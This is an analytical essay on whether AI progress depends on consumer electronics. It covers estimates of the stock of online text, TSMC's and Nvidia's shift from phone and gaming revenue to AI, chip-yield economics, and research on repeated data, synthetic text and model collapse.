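The gap between the two rules widens as compute grows. A 10,000-fold increase in compute requires 12 times as much data under Kaplan's rule and 100 times as much under Hoffmann's. Under Hoffmann's rule, a model trained with 10,000 times the compute of the 51-billion-parameter model would need 100 trillion tokens, about three-quarters of the 130 trillion that Villalobos and colleagues estimated for all of Common Crawl in 2024.

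The 20-token rule only addresses how to use training compute efficiently. A company that expects heavy use may prefer a smaller model, which costs less to run, and make up for its size with extra data. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) gives the example of a model that would have 30 billion parameters under the rule and will process 10 trillion tokens for its users. Training a 13.6-billion-parameter model on 2.84 times the data instead would cut total compute by 28%. Meta went much further with the largest version of Llama 3 available in early 2024, training a 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, over ten times the rule's amount (*How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, 2024). Meta could use data so freely because good text was still plentiful compared with accelerators.

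### How much text there is

Villalobos and colleagues, at the research group Epoch AI, asked when demand on this scale would meet the limit of what people write. For text from ordinary internet users, their supply model is

new text per year = H × p × w

where H is the world's population, p is the share of people online and w is the number of words an average user adds in a year. Adding up every year so far gives the stock. They took H from United Nations projections and had p follow an S-shaped curve that passes 50% in 2016 (2018 in the first version). They assumed that w stays constant at somewhere between 10,000 and 100,000 words. A curve of this general shape fitted the growth of Reddit posts better than steady exponential growth did.

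Books, research papers and much computer code come from professionals, so the first version estimated their supply differently, assuming that it grows with the world economy, at 4% to 5% a year. This matters for the dependence claim because a fall in the number of connected people would not directly reduce what novelists and scientists write.

The two versions differ by years on when the text runs out.

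| | 2022 version | 2024 version |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate of stock | 9 trillion words of high-quality text; about 740 trillion words of all kinds | 300 trillion tokens, after filtering and allowing for reuse |
| Range | 4.6 to 17 trillion for high-quality text; 69 to 71,000 trillion for all kinds | 100 to 1,000 trillion |
| Date of exhaustion | Before 2026 for high-quality text; 2030 to 2050 for the rest | 2026 to 2032, with 2028 the middle estimate |

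Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?*, a summary of the later version, gives two reasons for the change, neither of which involves more people going online. Researchers had found that carefully filtered web pages could train a model better than books and papers, which increased the supply of good text about fivefold. They had also found that models could be trained on the same text several times with little harm, which increased the effective supply by another factor of two to five.

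The first forecast was wrong. Its middle estimate was that high-quality text would run out in 2024, and models have kept improving since. The second is harder to judge because the period it covers has only just begun and the leading American companies generally don't publish how much text they use. Llama 3, released in April 2024, was trained on 15 trillion tokens, a twentieth of the estimated stock. When the first version of the study appeared, the largest datasets were doubling every 15.8 months. At that pace, a dataset the size of Llama 3's would grow to match the full stock by about the end of 2029. The study's range for the doubling time, 11 to 21 months, gives dates from 2028 to 2031. So the second forecast still looks reasonable, though the scenario in which companies train on 100 times the rule's amount and use up all the text by 2025 doesn't seem to have happened.

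Running out of public text wouldn't stop progress at once. Villalobos and colleagues think developers could keep progress going for another three to six years, at a slowing pace, by making models larger without adding data. Developers could also turn to private, synthetic or non-text data. But Tamay Besiroglu, who co-wrote the study, told reporters in 2024 that there was "a serious bottleneck here", according to PBS's *AI gold rush for chatbot training data*. If he is right, AI might soon depend on how quickly the world can connect more people.

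### What more connected people would add

Current numbers make that conclusion hard to accept. ITU (2026), the United Nations agency for digital technologies, estimates that 6.3 billion people, or 76% of the population, are online in 2026, up from 6.1 billion in 2025. If each writes 50,000 words a year, they add

8.3 billion × 0.76 × 50,000 ≈ 315 trillion words

or about 400 trillion tokens. That is within the 180 trillion to 500 trillion tokens that Villalobos and colleagues estimated for 2024.

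A 10% rise in any of the three terms has the same effect, but some can rise further than others. Connecting all 2 billion people who are still offline would increase the yearly flow by about 32%, and could happen only once. Population grows by less than 1% a year. Output per user could plausibly be anywhere from 10,000 to 100,000 words a year, which puts the flow between 63 trillion and 630 trillion words. Once most people are online, the flow therefore depends mostly on how much each person writes where a developer can use it. The formula doesn't include the number of devices, because a second phone or a newer laptop adds text only if it leads its owner to write more.

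The stock of users' text responds even more slowly than the flow. In the first version of the study, the stock grows by about 8% a year, so it equals roughly 12 years of current output. The table shows how five years of a different flow would change the stock, starting from 12 years' worth and ignoring other growth. The last column assumes that datasets keep doubling every 15.8 months.

| Yearly flow | Stock after five years | Change from no shock | Shift in exhaustion date |
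|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 17 | None | None |
| Everyone online, writing as much as current users | 18.6 | +9% | About 2 months later |
| Output per user doubles | 22 | +29% | About 6 months later |
| Flow halves | 14.5 | −15% | About 4 months earlier |

These figures are rough, but demand for data was growing by well over 50% a year and supply by 8%, so even a large change in supply moves the date very little.

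From GPT-3 in 2020 to Llama 3 in 2024, the amount of text used to train a single model grew 50-fold. The number of internet users grew by 1.8% a year, or about 7% over the same period. Nearly all the extra data came from developers using more of what was already online.

Datasets could grow faster than the stock of text only because so much of it was unused. Once developers have used it all, their datasets can grow no faster than the stock. Even then, more devices would not keep AI growing as before. On Hoffmann's proportions, 8% more data supports about 17% more compute, but training compute grew about 10,000-fold in the five years between GPT-2 and GPT-4, or more than sixfold a year. No plausible increase in the number of people online could keep up with that, so developers would need another source of improvement whether or not device makers prospered.

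### Duplicates, quality and small languages

Much of what connected people upload is duplicated. The 2022 version of the study assumed that people share each picture between 5 and 15 times, and the 2024 version assumed that only 10% of emails are unique. Some of the rest is of little use for training a model. In YFCC100M, the most common caption is "OLYMPUS DIGITAL CAMERA", which the camera filled in automatically. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) counts 184,889 photos with that caption.

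Villalobos and colleagues estimated that developers can use between 10% and 40% of deduplicated web text. Better filtering that raised that share from 10% to 20% would immediately double the usable supply, including text from earlier years, while doubling the number of users would double only the text written from then on.

The argument for connecting more people is stronger for languages that few people use online. About 45% of the pages in Common Crawl are in English. ITU finds that 93% of people in high-income countries use the internet, compared with 32% in low-income ones. If a language has 5 million speakers and 32% of them each write 50,000 words a year online, of which 10% to 40% are usable, they produce 8 billion to 32 billion usable words a year. At that rate, they would take 35 to 140 years to write as much text as Chinchilla was trained on. With 93% of them online, it would take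 12 to 48 years. The real shortage may be smaller, since a model can apply what it learns in one language to another, or larger, since many speakers write online in a more widespread language. In either case, new users make a real difference, though mainly to how well AI works in their own language.

### Keeping what people have made

The supply model counts everything people have ever put online, including pages that have since disappeared. Villalobos and colleagues cite estimates that between 2% and 16% of web links stop working each year. If new text adds 8% to the stock each year and text disappears at the same rate as links break, the stock's annual change would be between 6% growth and an 8% decline. The true loss is smaller, because some pages only move to a new address. Lost pages may explain why Google's index showed no upward trend over about a decade in which the number of internet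 users kept rising, though Google may also limit the size of its index on purpose.

Once someone has copied a web page, its survival no longer depends on its author or the device they used. Developers built the RefinedWeb training dataset by filtering every Common Crawl record from 2008 to June 2023. It contains about 5 trillion tokens, according to the survey of language models. At the 4.4 characters per token that Villalobos and colleagues measured for RefinedWeb, that is about 22 terabytes of plain text, which fits on a few hard disks. A large part of the world's population created the text using computers and phones, but keeping it requires only those disks and occasional replacements. A model needs new text to learn about recent events, but far less than it needs to learn a language.

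Cameras offer the strongest case for a link between the number of devices and the amount of data, because they can record without anyone having to write. Villalobos and colleagues note that manufacturers made 7 billion image sensors in 2020. If all of them recorded continuously, they would produce about 2 × 10¹⁷ seconds of video in a year, a thousand times the amount on the web. People upload about 1 trillion seconds a year to YouTube, roughly 1/200,000 of what those sensors could record. Developers could therefore get much more video by persuading people to record and share more with the cameras they already own than by waiting for them to buy new ones.

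## 2020 to 2026: AI overtakes phones as the main customer for advanced chips

In 2020 some AI companies were already designing their own accelerators, but phone makers still bought almost half of what TSMC sold. A worldwide chip shortage began the same year. Device makers ran out of chips while AI researchers kept working, so the shortage can look like a test of whether advanced AI depends on consumer electronics.

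### The shortage of 2020 to 2022

Carmakers cut their chip orders in the spring of 2020 because they expected a long slump. Meanwhile, people working and studying at home bought computers, tablets and consoles. Car sales recovered within months, but other customers had already taken the factory capacity. Most of the scarce parts were cheap ones, such as power-management chips, display drivers and microcontrollers (small processors that each control one simple function, such as opening a car window). Manufacturers make these parts on production lines that are often more than ten years old, and they had built few new lines for them because the chips sell for so little.

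The car industry lost the most output, building millions fewer vehicles in 2021 than it had planned. Apple estimated that chip shortages and factory disruptions cost it about $6 billion in sales in three months of that year. The missing parts were often worth a few dollars each. Carmakers would have paid three times the price because they couldn't finish a car without them.

AI training doesn't seem to have slowed. In April 2022, less than two years after GPT-3, Google described PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters trained on 780 billion tokens. By the formula used earlier, training it took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, eight times as many as GPT-3. Google trained it on accelerators of its own design. Nvidia's customers also received many more chips than before. TSMC made Nvidia's main accelerator of the time, the A100, while Samsung made the chips for most of its new gaming cards, so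 demand for gaming cards during the shortage took few wafers from AI.

The shortage is a weak test of the dependence claim, mainly because chip production was rising. TSMC shipped 12.5% more wafers in the first quarter of 2022 than a year earlier (*Quarterly Management Report*, 2022). On that quarter's results call, TSMC (2022) reported growing sales to all six of its customer groups, and its automotive chip sales rose by nearly three-quarters over 2022. The value of foundry output set a record for the 11th quarter in a row, partly because prices rose, according to TrendForce figures republished by TechPowerUp. Customers were also ordering extra chips to be safe, as TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, acknowledged (AllMind AI, *TSM Q1 2022 Earnings Call*).

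So supply had grown, but demand had grown more. The dependence claim is about the opposite case, in which device makers stop buying chips and the factories lose their income. The shortage is also weak evidence about AI developers, because they were a small group of customers and used few of the scarce chips.

That second point no longer holds. In July 2026, Wei said that the only older types of chip in short supply were those connected with AI, especially the power-management chips that data centers need in large numbers. TSMC makes them on 90-nanometer and 180-nanometer lines, according to LSEG's transcript, *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). A shortage like the one that delayed cars in 2021 could now delay AI servers.

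### TSMC's sales to phone makers and to AI

TSMC divides its revenue by use. Phones have their own category, and AI accelerators fall under high-performance computing (HPC). The table shows both categories from 2019 on, with amounts in New Taiwan dollars (about 32 to the US dollar in 2026). The 2019 shares come from S&P Global and the rest from TSMC. Most amounts in the last two columns are approximate because they are the shares multiplied by total revenue.

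| Period | Total revenue (NT$ billion) | Phone share | HPC share | Phone revenue (NT$ billion) | HPC revenue (NT$ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 1,070 | 49% | 30% | 520 | 320 |
| 2020 | 1,339 | 48% | 33% | 640 | 440 |
| 2021 | 1,587 | 44% | 37% | 700 | 590 |
| 2022 | 2,264 | 39% | 41% | 890 | 930 |
| 2023 | 2,162 | 38% | 43% | 820 | 930 |
| 2024 | 2,890 | 35% | 51% | 1,010 | 1,470 |
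| 2025 | 3,800 | 29% | 58% | 1,100 | 2,200 |
| Q2 2026 | 1,270 | 22% | 66% | 280 | 840 |
| Q3 2026 | 1,494 | 21% | 68% | 310 | 1,020 |

Phone makers spent about twice as much at TSMC in 2025 as in 2019, but their share of its revenue fell because revenue from high-performance computing (HPC) grew nearly sevenfold. This period shows that AI can become a larger customer than phones, but it gives no evidence of what happens to a foundry when phone orders collapse.

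A fall in phone sales also doesn't necessarily reduce TSMC's revenue. Phone shipments fell 9% in 2020, according to TSMC's annual report for that year, but its phone revenue rose by more than a fifth because phone makers were buying more advanced and more expensive chips for each handset. Forecasters who use handset sales to judge how well chip factories are doing could therefore be badly misled.

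High-performance computing (HPC) first passed phones in TSMC's sales in the first quarter of 2022, by 41% to 40%, but AI was probably not the main reason. The segment ranges from basic PC processors and game console chips to the largest AI accelerators, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC posts record quarter results*. Counterpoint Research's *TSMC’s Quarterly High-performance Computing Sales Surpass Smartphones for First Time* (2022) names Apple as the likely top HPC customer of 2021, because Apple had begun putting its own processors in its computers and tablets, which are also consumer products. Phones drew level again at 43% each in the last quarter of 2023, according to AnandTech's *TSMC Posts Q4'23 Earnings*, while TSMC was increasing production of its new 3-nanometer chips. HPC has been well ahead since 2024.

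TSMC rarely gives a figure for AI accelerators alone. In January 2026 Wei put them at a "high-teens percent" of 2025 revenue, according to LSEG's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). If the share was 18%, accelerators brought in about $22 billion, still less than the roughly $35 billion from phones, even though HPC as a whole brought in about twice as much as phones.

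AI accelerators have probably now overtaken phones as a source of revenue for TSMC. TSMC (2025) reported revenue of $33.1 billion for the third quarter of 2025, with 57% from high-performance computing (HPC), which includes accelerators, and 30% from phones. *台积电法说会* (张, 2026), a Chinese transcript of the company's October 2026 results call, puts revenue a year later at $46.7 billion. Phone revenue had barely changed, from $9.9 billion to $9.8 billion, while HPC revenue had risen from $18.9 billion to $31.8 billion. If accelerators were 18% of total revenue in the earlier quarter, they brought in about $6 billion. They could still be below phones a year later only if they accounted for no more than $4 billion of HPC's $13 billion increase. The rest of HPC would then have had to grow by about 70%, while TSMC was describing consumer demand as weak.

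Some of that growth came from other AI hardware. Wei said that AI agents, which carry out long tasks by running many programs, were increasing demand for ordinary server processors as well as accelerators. He also mentioned networking chips. Including these chips makes AI's lead over phones larger, though TSMC doesn't publish a total.

### Nvidia's sales to gamers and to data centers

The change at Nvidia was even greater. Its financial years end in late January, so most of each one falls in the previous calendar year.

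| Year ending January | Gaming revenue ($ billion) | Data-center revenue ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 5.5 | 3.0 |
| 2021 | 7.8 | 6.7 |
| 2022 | 12.5 | 10.6 |
| 2023 | 9.1 | 15.0 |
| 2024 | 10.4 | 47.5 |
| 2025 | 11.4 | 115.2 |
| 2026 | 16.0 | 193.7 |

Some of the early growth had other causes. Nvidia bought Mellanox, a maker of data-center networking equipment, in 2020, and cryptocurrency miners bought many of its gaming cards in 2021. But by the year ending January 2026, Nvidia's data-center revenue was 12 times its gaming revenue.

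The year to January 2023 comes closer to a test of the dependence claim than the chip shortage does. Nvidia's gaming revenue fell 27% as shops and distributors worked through unsold cards, yet the company released its H100 accelerator that year and its data-center revenue rose 41%. Ten years earlier, such a fall would have threatened the research budget that AI hardware depended on. By the year to January 2025, Nvidia was spending about $13 billion on research and development, more than its gaming revenue. Data-center customers now pay for most of the development of gaming cards.

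But designing a chip is much cheaper than building the factory to make it. Nvidia could easily manage without sales to gamers and still depend on phone makers' orders to keep TSMC's factories affordable.

### Could AI pay for TSMC's factories?

A simple calculation gives an idea of whether TSMC could keep building without phone makers. If R is its revenue, m its operating margin and s the share of revenue it loses, and it saves no costs at all when the orders disappear, then

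remaining operating profit = R × (m − s)

In the second quarter of 2026, TSMC (2026) reported revenue of $40.2 billion and an operating profit of $24.2 billion, a margin of 60.3%. Phones brought in 22% of revenue, or $8.8 billion. Subtracting that phone revenue from operating profit leaves $15.4 billion, close to the $15.7 billion the company spent on factories and equipment that quarter.

The same calculation for earlier periods gives very different answers.

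| Period | Revenue ($ billion) | Operating margin | Phone share | Profit left without phones ($ billion) | Capital spending ($ billion) | Profit left as share of capital spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2021 | 12.9 | 41.5% | 45% | −0.5 | 8.8 | Below zero |
| Q1 2022 | 17.6 | 45.6% | 40% | 1.0 | 9.4 | 10% |
| 2024 | 90 | 45.7% | 35% | 9.6 | 29.8 | 32% |
| 2025 | 122 | 50.8% | 29% | 26.6 | 40.9 | 65% |
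| Q2 2026 | 40.2 | 60.3% | 22% | 15.4 | 15.7 | 98% |
| Q3 2026 | 46.7 | 58.7% | 21% | 17.6 | 13.8 | 128% |

In early 2021, losing the phone makers would have pushed TSMC into an operating loss. By the third quarter of 2026, it could have lost them and still covered all its capital spending from the remaining profit. Capital spending that quarter was low for the year, but the remaining profit also exceeded the quarterly average of about $15.5 billion implied by the 2026 budget of $60 billion to $64 billion. TSMC now depends on AI as it once depended on phones. Without the whole HPC segment, it would have lost $2.3 billion in the second quarter.

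The calculation is crude, and several of its simplifications make the result look worse than it would be. A foundry that makes fewer wafers buys fewer chemicals and less power. Operating profit already subtracts depreciation on existing factories, which uses no cash that quarter. TSMC's operations generated about $25 billion of cash in the second quarter, and it held $110 billion in cash and securities. Most importantly, it could sell much of the freed capacity to other customers. Wei called the gap between demand and supply for the newest chips "very big", and TSMC is already converting 5-nanometer equipment to make 3-nanometer chips. Some freed wafers would have to wait for packaging, because Wei also said that a shortage of packaging capacity was limiting his customers' growth. Server processors could probably use part of the rest.

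Other omissions make the result look too favorable. Fixed costs would be spread over fewer wafers. If phones used 22% of wafers and no other customer replaced them, the factory cost of each remaining wafer would rise by 28%, or from $6,700 to about $8,600 in the earlier example. A collapse of all consumer electronics would also take away more than phones. HPC products other than accelerators made up about 40% of TSMC's revenue in 2025. If half of this, 20% of revenue, came from computers, tablets and consoles, and the share was the same in 2026, losing it along with phones would have left $7.4 billion in the second quarter, less than half of capital spending. TSMC would still have been profitable, but to expand at the same speed it would have had to borrow, use its savings or raise prices.

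AI customers could probably bear higher prices. In the illustrative figures from the discussion of factory costs, a wafer yields 60 large accelerators, so an extra $1,900 a wafer adds about $32 to each. To make up all $8.8 billion of lost phone revenue in the second quarter, TSMC would have had to charge its HPC customers about a third more. That is a large increase, but the chip accounts for only part of an accelerator's price, and memory makers have recently obtained much larger increases.

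In July 2026 Wei said that rising component prices were hurting consumer markets. On the same call, TSMC raised its capital budget for the year, which had been set at $52 billion to $56 billion. Asked by an analyst what was behind the higher spending and sales forecasts, Wei replied, "It's all AI related, everything." He also cited rising equipment prices, so capacity will grow by less than the spending increase suggests. The strong version of the dependence claim would be undermined if a foundry kept building leading-edge lines because of AI despite a steep and lasting fall in phone orders. TSMC is building such lines while device demand is weak, but it hasn't had that kind of fall in phone orders.

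### Why phones come first on a new process

Phone makers have also usually been the first large customers for a new generation of chip manufacturing, when many chips still come out faulty. Revenue figures don't measure this contribution.

Small chips suit that period better than large ones. In a standard model, if defects are scattered randomly across a wafer, the share of working chips is

yield = e^(−A × D)

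where A is the chip's area in square centimeters and D is the number of defects per square centimeter. Take a phone processor of 1 square centimeter and an accelerator of 8.

| Defects per square centimeter | Phone chips that work | Accelerators that work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, early in production | 61%, or about 300 of 500 on a wafer | 2%, or about 1 of 60 |
| 0.1, a mature process | 90%, or about 450 of 500 | 45%, or about 27 of 60 |

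At the higher defect rate, a phone maker can already sell a product, while an accelerator maker gets only one good chip from a whole wafer. In practice, accelerator designers do better because they include spare circuits and switch off faulty ones. But they still benefit from waiting while engineers use phone orders to find and remove the sources of defects.

Phone chips also reached the 3-nanometer generation before AI accelerators did. TSMC's *Quarterly Management Report* (2024) shows that 3-nanometer chips went from nothing to 15% of the company's wafer revenue during 2023. Apple was the main early customer. heise online's *TSMC achieves record revenue and doesn't believe in a bursting AI bubble* reports that Apple and MediaTek, a designer of phone processors, were using 3-nanometer production while Nvidia's Blackwell and AMD's MI300 accelerators still belonged to the 5-nanometer generation.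 Nvidia moved to 3 nanometers with Rubin, the successor to Blackwell, about three years after the first iPhones with 3-nanometer chips.

The first 2-nanometer products were also mostly for consumers. Intel and Samsung reached the market before TSMC, Intel with the Panther Lake laptop processor and Samsung with the Exynos 2600 phone processor. TSMC started volume production in the last quarter of 2025. It doesn't list its customers, though it attributes demand to both phones and AI. AMD said in 2025 that its Venice server processor was the first high-performance computing design completed for TSMC's process, and MediaTek announced later that year that it had completed a phone processor design for it.

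Venice suggests that another customer could take the phone makers' place. AMD builds its server processors from several small chips, so they tolerate defects much as a phone processor does. Their buyers can also pay more, and engineers would learn as much from making them as from making phone chips. It is unclear whether server processors could supply enough volume early on, and no one has yet tried to launch a generation without phones.

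TSMC expected 2-nanometer production to reduce its gross margin by 3 to 4 percentage points in the second half of 2026, which gives some idea of the cost of these early months. On third-quarter revenue, that is $1.4 billion to $1.9 billion a quarter. Without phone orders the process would mature more slowly and the cost would be higher, but even three times that amount would be about a fifth of TSMC's operating profit. Losing the first customers for a new generation would probably delay it and make it more expensive, but TSMC seems to have little reason to cancel it while AI customers are waiting.

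AI demand has led TSMC to keep adding capacity for older processes for longer. Wei said in October 2026 that the company usually stopped adding capacity once a process reached its target size, but it is now adding several 3-nanometer plants. The new plants in Tainan are due to start production in 2027 and 2028, years after phone makers began moving to newer processes. If the next generation of chips were late, AI companies could still get more compute by buying more current chips, although these would use more power than the newer ones for the same work.

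### If AI spending falls

Phones are most valuable to TSMC as a second source of income. If HPC revenue had been half as large in the third quarter of 2026, again with no costs saved, TSMC would still have made an operating profit of $11.5 billion. It could have covered its capital spending by trimming it modestly or drawing a little on its cash. If it had also lost all its phone revenue, the profit would have been $1.7 billion. AI therefore depends less on phone makers during an AI boom than after one, when their orders could keep the newest factories running until AI demand recovered.

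An AI slump would be hard for TSMC to predict. Customers now discuss their needs two or three years ahead, but Wei says it takes five to seven years to develop a new process and bring it to high volume. So the company has to invest based on forecasts from customers who all hope to win. "All the truth together is not a truth," Wei said in July, meaning that each customer may honestly expect to grow even though their forecasts can't all come true. TSMC checks the progress of its customers' data centers to make sure its chips won't sit in storage. Wei was confident about demand to 2029 or 2030, but wasn't sure whether it would dip before then.

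The years after the chip shortage are a mild precedent. Customers who had built up extra stock bought less, and TSMC's revenue fell 4.5% in 2023. Its phone revenue fell by about 8%, while revenue from high-performance computing was flat. TSMC's capital spending fell from an average of about $33 billion a year in 2021 and 2022 to about $30 billion in each of the next two years. The downturn didn't stop the 3-nanometer launch or the work on 2 nanometers. But the decline was small, and both phone and high-performance computing customers stayed.

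In the autumn of 2026, investors began to worry about AI investment. On October 15, the day TSMC announced a record profit, Taiwan's stock market closed down 3.41%, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026) and its other coverage that day. TSMC's shares fell 2%, which 黃 (2026), in *台積電財報》Q3稅後純益達7,630億、EPS 29.43元 2奈米營收占比來到8%*, attributed to a slump in US technology and chip shares. The Philadelphia index of chip stocks had just fallen 4.3%, as unexpectedly high US inflation added to doubts about AI investment.

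By mid-October, orders had not fallen with share prices. TSMC raised its forecast for 2026 revenue growth from slightly above 40% to about 44% and left its capital budget unchanged. It declined to give a budget beyond 2026, saying it was too early. According to 张, analysts' forecasts for its 2027 capital spending averaged $75 billion, with Goldman Sachs at $85 billion and UBS at $90 billion. But orders respond to share prices late, because cloud companies have already committed to the buildings and chips they need for the coming year. Lower share prices make it more expensive for them to finance the next round of investment, and the effect would appear first in their spending plans for 2027 and 2028.

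## 2023 to 2026: training data beyond the public web

As unused public text grew scarce, developers reused existing text, had models write new text and trained models on tasks that a computer can grade. They also learned from their own users and collected video of people working with their hands. Several of these methods use more compute to make up for a lack of human data, which makes AI less dependent on people's phones and computers but more dependent on chip factories.

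### Repeating the same text

Developers had usually shown a large language model most of its text only once. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters to see what further passes would add. One model read 44 billion tokens four times. Its loss was only 0.5% higher than that of a model of the same size that read 178 billion different tokens once. Their results fit the formula

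effective data = U × (1 + 15 × (1 − e^(−R/15)))

where U is the number of different tokens and R is the number of passes after the first. Four passes are then worth 3.7 times the original text, and 16 passes about 10.5 times. No amount of repetition is worth more than 16 times.

The formula leaves out the harm that repetition does once a model starts memorizing its text. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, added a penalty that grows with each extra pass, and grows faster for large models with little text. They tested it with 500 million tokens and a fixed compute budget. The standard rule, which treats repeated text as new, called for a 700-million-parameter model and ten passes. Theirs called for 2.2 billion parameters and three passes. The larger model had a perplexity of 17.7, compared with 20.4 for the smaller one. (Perplexity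 is a measure of prediction error, so lower is better.)

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, compared repeated text directly with fresh text. A second pass was worth 87% to 102% as much as new text. Repeated text fell to half the value of new text, on average, after four or five passes for models trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten passes at 300 tokens per parameter. The harm was roughly proportional to

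extra passes × parameters / different tokens

so doubling a model's size without adding text costs about as much as doubling the extra passes. On one fixed collection of text, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. Repetition should therefore help less if models keep growing and the supply of text doesn't.

Better training methods can get more out of the same text. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) studied how best to train on only 200 million tokens with unlimited compute. They used up to 30 times the usual weight decay, a setting that keeps a model's weights small and discourages memorizing. They also trained several models separately and averaged their predictions. Together, five 1.4-billion-parameter models did as well as the standard method would have with 3.75 times as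 much text. They estimate that unlimited compute would raise this to 5.17 times.

Achieving that gain took about 1.3 × 10²⁰ operations if each of the five models made 16 passes over the text, as the team's settings imply. That is roughly 10,000 times the compute that training on the same text would use under the 20-token rule.

In *q0*, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) repeated the data many more times, training a 1.8-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens. They saved many versions of the model during training, had each learn partly from the one before, and combined them. After 960 passes in total, the combination matched a basic method given 12.9 times as much text. But with 256 passes, eight ordinary models had matched the basic method given about 10 times as much text, so the further gain was small for the work involved.

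It isn't clear how well these methods would work for a leading model, which is trained on trillions of tokens. The largest dataset Kim and colleagues used for training from scratch had 1.6 billion. They also tried a more practical case, extra mathematics training for an existing 3-billion-parameter model. Eight combined copies, trained repeatedly on the same 4 billion tokens, averaged 40.6% on three math tests, compared with 39.2% for one model trained on 73 billion tokens.

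Even a much smaller gain in efficiency would matter more than new internet users. Connecting everyone who is still offline would add about 9% to the stock of text over five years, whereas using existing text 1.5 times as efficiently is like adding 50% at once. Part of that gain is already counted, because the estimated stock allows for some repetition. The extra training passes require accelerators but no additional phones.

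### Text written by models

Developers can also have a model write training text, usually starting from something a person wrote. They may ask the model to restate a web page in clear prose or as questions and answers, turn an outline into a textbook chapter, or solve a math problem step by step. Another model then trains on the result.

*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues at Meta, 2025) compared these recipes by training over 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters. Rewritten pages alone were no better than the original web pages. But on large datasets, a mixture of one-third rewritten pages and two-thirds web pages reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than web pages alone. Textbook chapters alone did clearly worse than web pages. The web pages were unfiltered, so part of the benefit of rewriting may have come from cleaning up bad text.

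*Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) reports a smaller benefit. In its tests, training on 32 rewrites of each document was as useful as having 1.48 times as much data. Combining the versions of each document into one very long document raised that to 1.80 times.

By late 2026 some developers were using synthetic text on a large scale. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) describes six open models from the Institute of Foundation Models at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, the largest with 375 billion parameters. Four of the six were trained on the same 22 trillion tokens. About 10 trillion tokens of the project's training text were synthetic, including solutions to 250 million math problems and 259 million invented programming tasks.

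The developers worried mainly about repetitive output. They varied several features of each request independently, which gave 66 billion possible combinations for programming tasks alone. They also based synthetic text on documents from an index of 994 million web pages.

They didn't check most of the answers. They believed that a wrong solution still contains thousands of useful tokens, and that an error such as 2 + 2 = 5 spoils only one of them. The largest model came first or second on most coding and agent tests against four other open models, but was weaker on expert science questions. The synthetic text clearly didn't ruin the model, though these results don't show how much it helped.

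Writing the text also took less compute than training on it. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so one 32-billion-parameter model used about 5 × 10²² operations to write the 800 billion tokens of math solutions. Training the largest K2-Horizon model took about 2 × 10²⁴, roughly 40 times as many. The true gap is smaller, because the developers threw away some output and chips usually generate text less efficiently than they train models.

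Training on synthetic text still depends on human writing. *It's All Training* (2026) describes a 600-million-parameter model trained only on synthetic text that its developers built from 50,000 Wikipedia articles. But a model that can write good training text has normally learned from trillions of tokens first, so a count of the data behind the 600-million-parameter model should include those tokens as well as the articles.

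### Model collapse

The main objection to synthetic text is model collapse, in which models trained on the output of earlier models get worse with each generation. Rare material disappears first. If a model should use a certain word once in a million tokens and writes a million tokens, the chance that the word never appears is

(1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 37%

A new model trained only on that output has no way to learn the word, so later generations lose it as well.

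Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, tested what happens when language models are trained on text written by earlier models. They trained a small language model from Meta on Wikipedia articles, had it write a replacement for the whole dataset, trained the next model on the replacement, and repeated the cycle. When they kept none of the original articles, prediction errors rose and the text became strange. Given a passage about medieval church towers, one early model in the cycle wrote about St. Peter's Basilica in Buenos Aires. When they added back 10% of the original articles each time, performance fell only slightly.

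In practice, though, developers don't throw away their old data. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues ran a similar cycle with small models trained on children's stories. Loss rose when each generation's output replaced the earlier data, but stayed level or fell when they kept all the data.

They used a simple statistical model to explain the difference. If each generation's output replaces the last, every generation adds the same amount of error, and the total grows without limit. If the data accumulate, generation i supplies only 1/i of the dataset and adds 1/i² as much error as the first. The total is then 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … times the first generation's error, which never exceeds 1.65 times. The evidence from real models is less clear, because the "real" stories had themselves come from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and image models still got slowly worse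 when the data accumulated.

Part of the remaining dispute is about what counts as collapse. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions in 28 papers. Some researchers count any rise in error as collapse, while others require the error to grow without limit. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that developers can easily avoid the worst outcomes, but that rare material is still at risk.

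Other research gives more cause for concern. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites research suggesting that keeping old data only delays collapse, and that each generation may need fresh human data. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving. This is hard to reconcile with K2-Horizon, which used far more. One likely reason for the difference is that the proof applies to a simplified statistical model, while K2-Horizon's developers chose their prompts carefully and kept trillions of tokens of web text. The type of synthetic text also seems to matter, not just the amount, since Kang and colleagues found no damage from rewritten pages but some signs of collapse with textbook chapters. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) still describes collapse as inevitable for models trained only on synthetic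 data, and its remedies include keeping enough real data in the mix.

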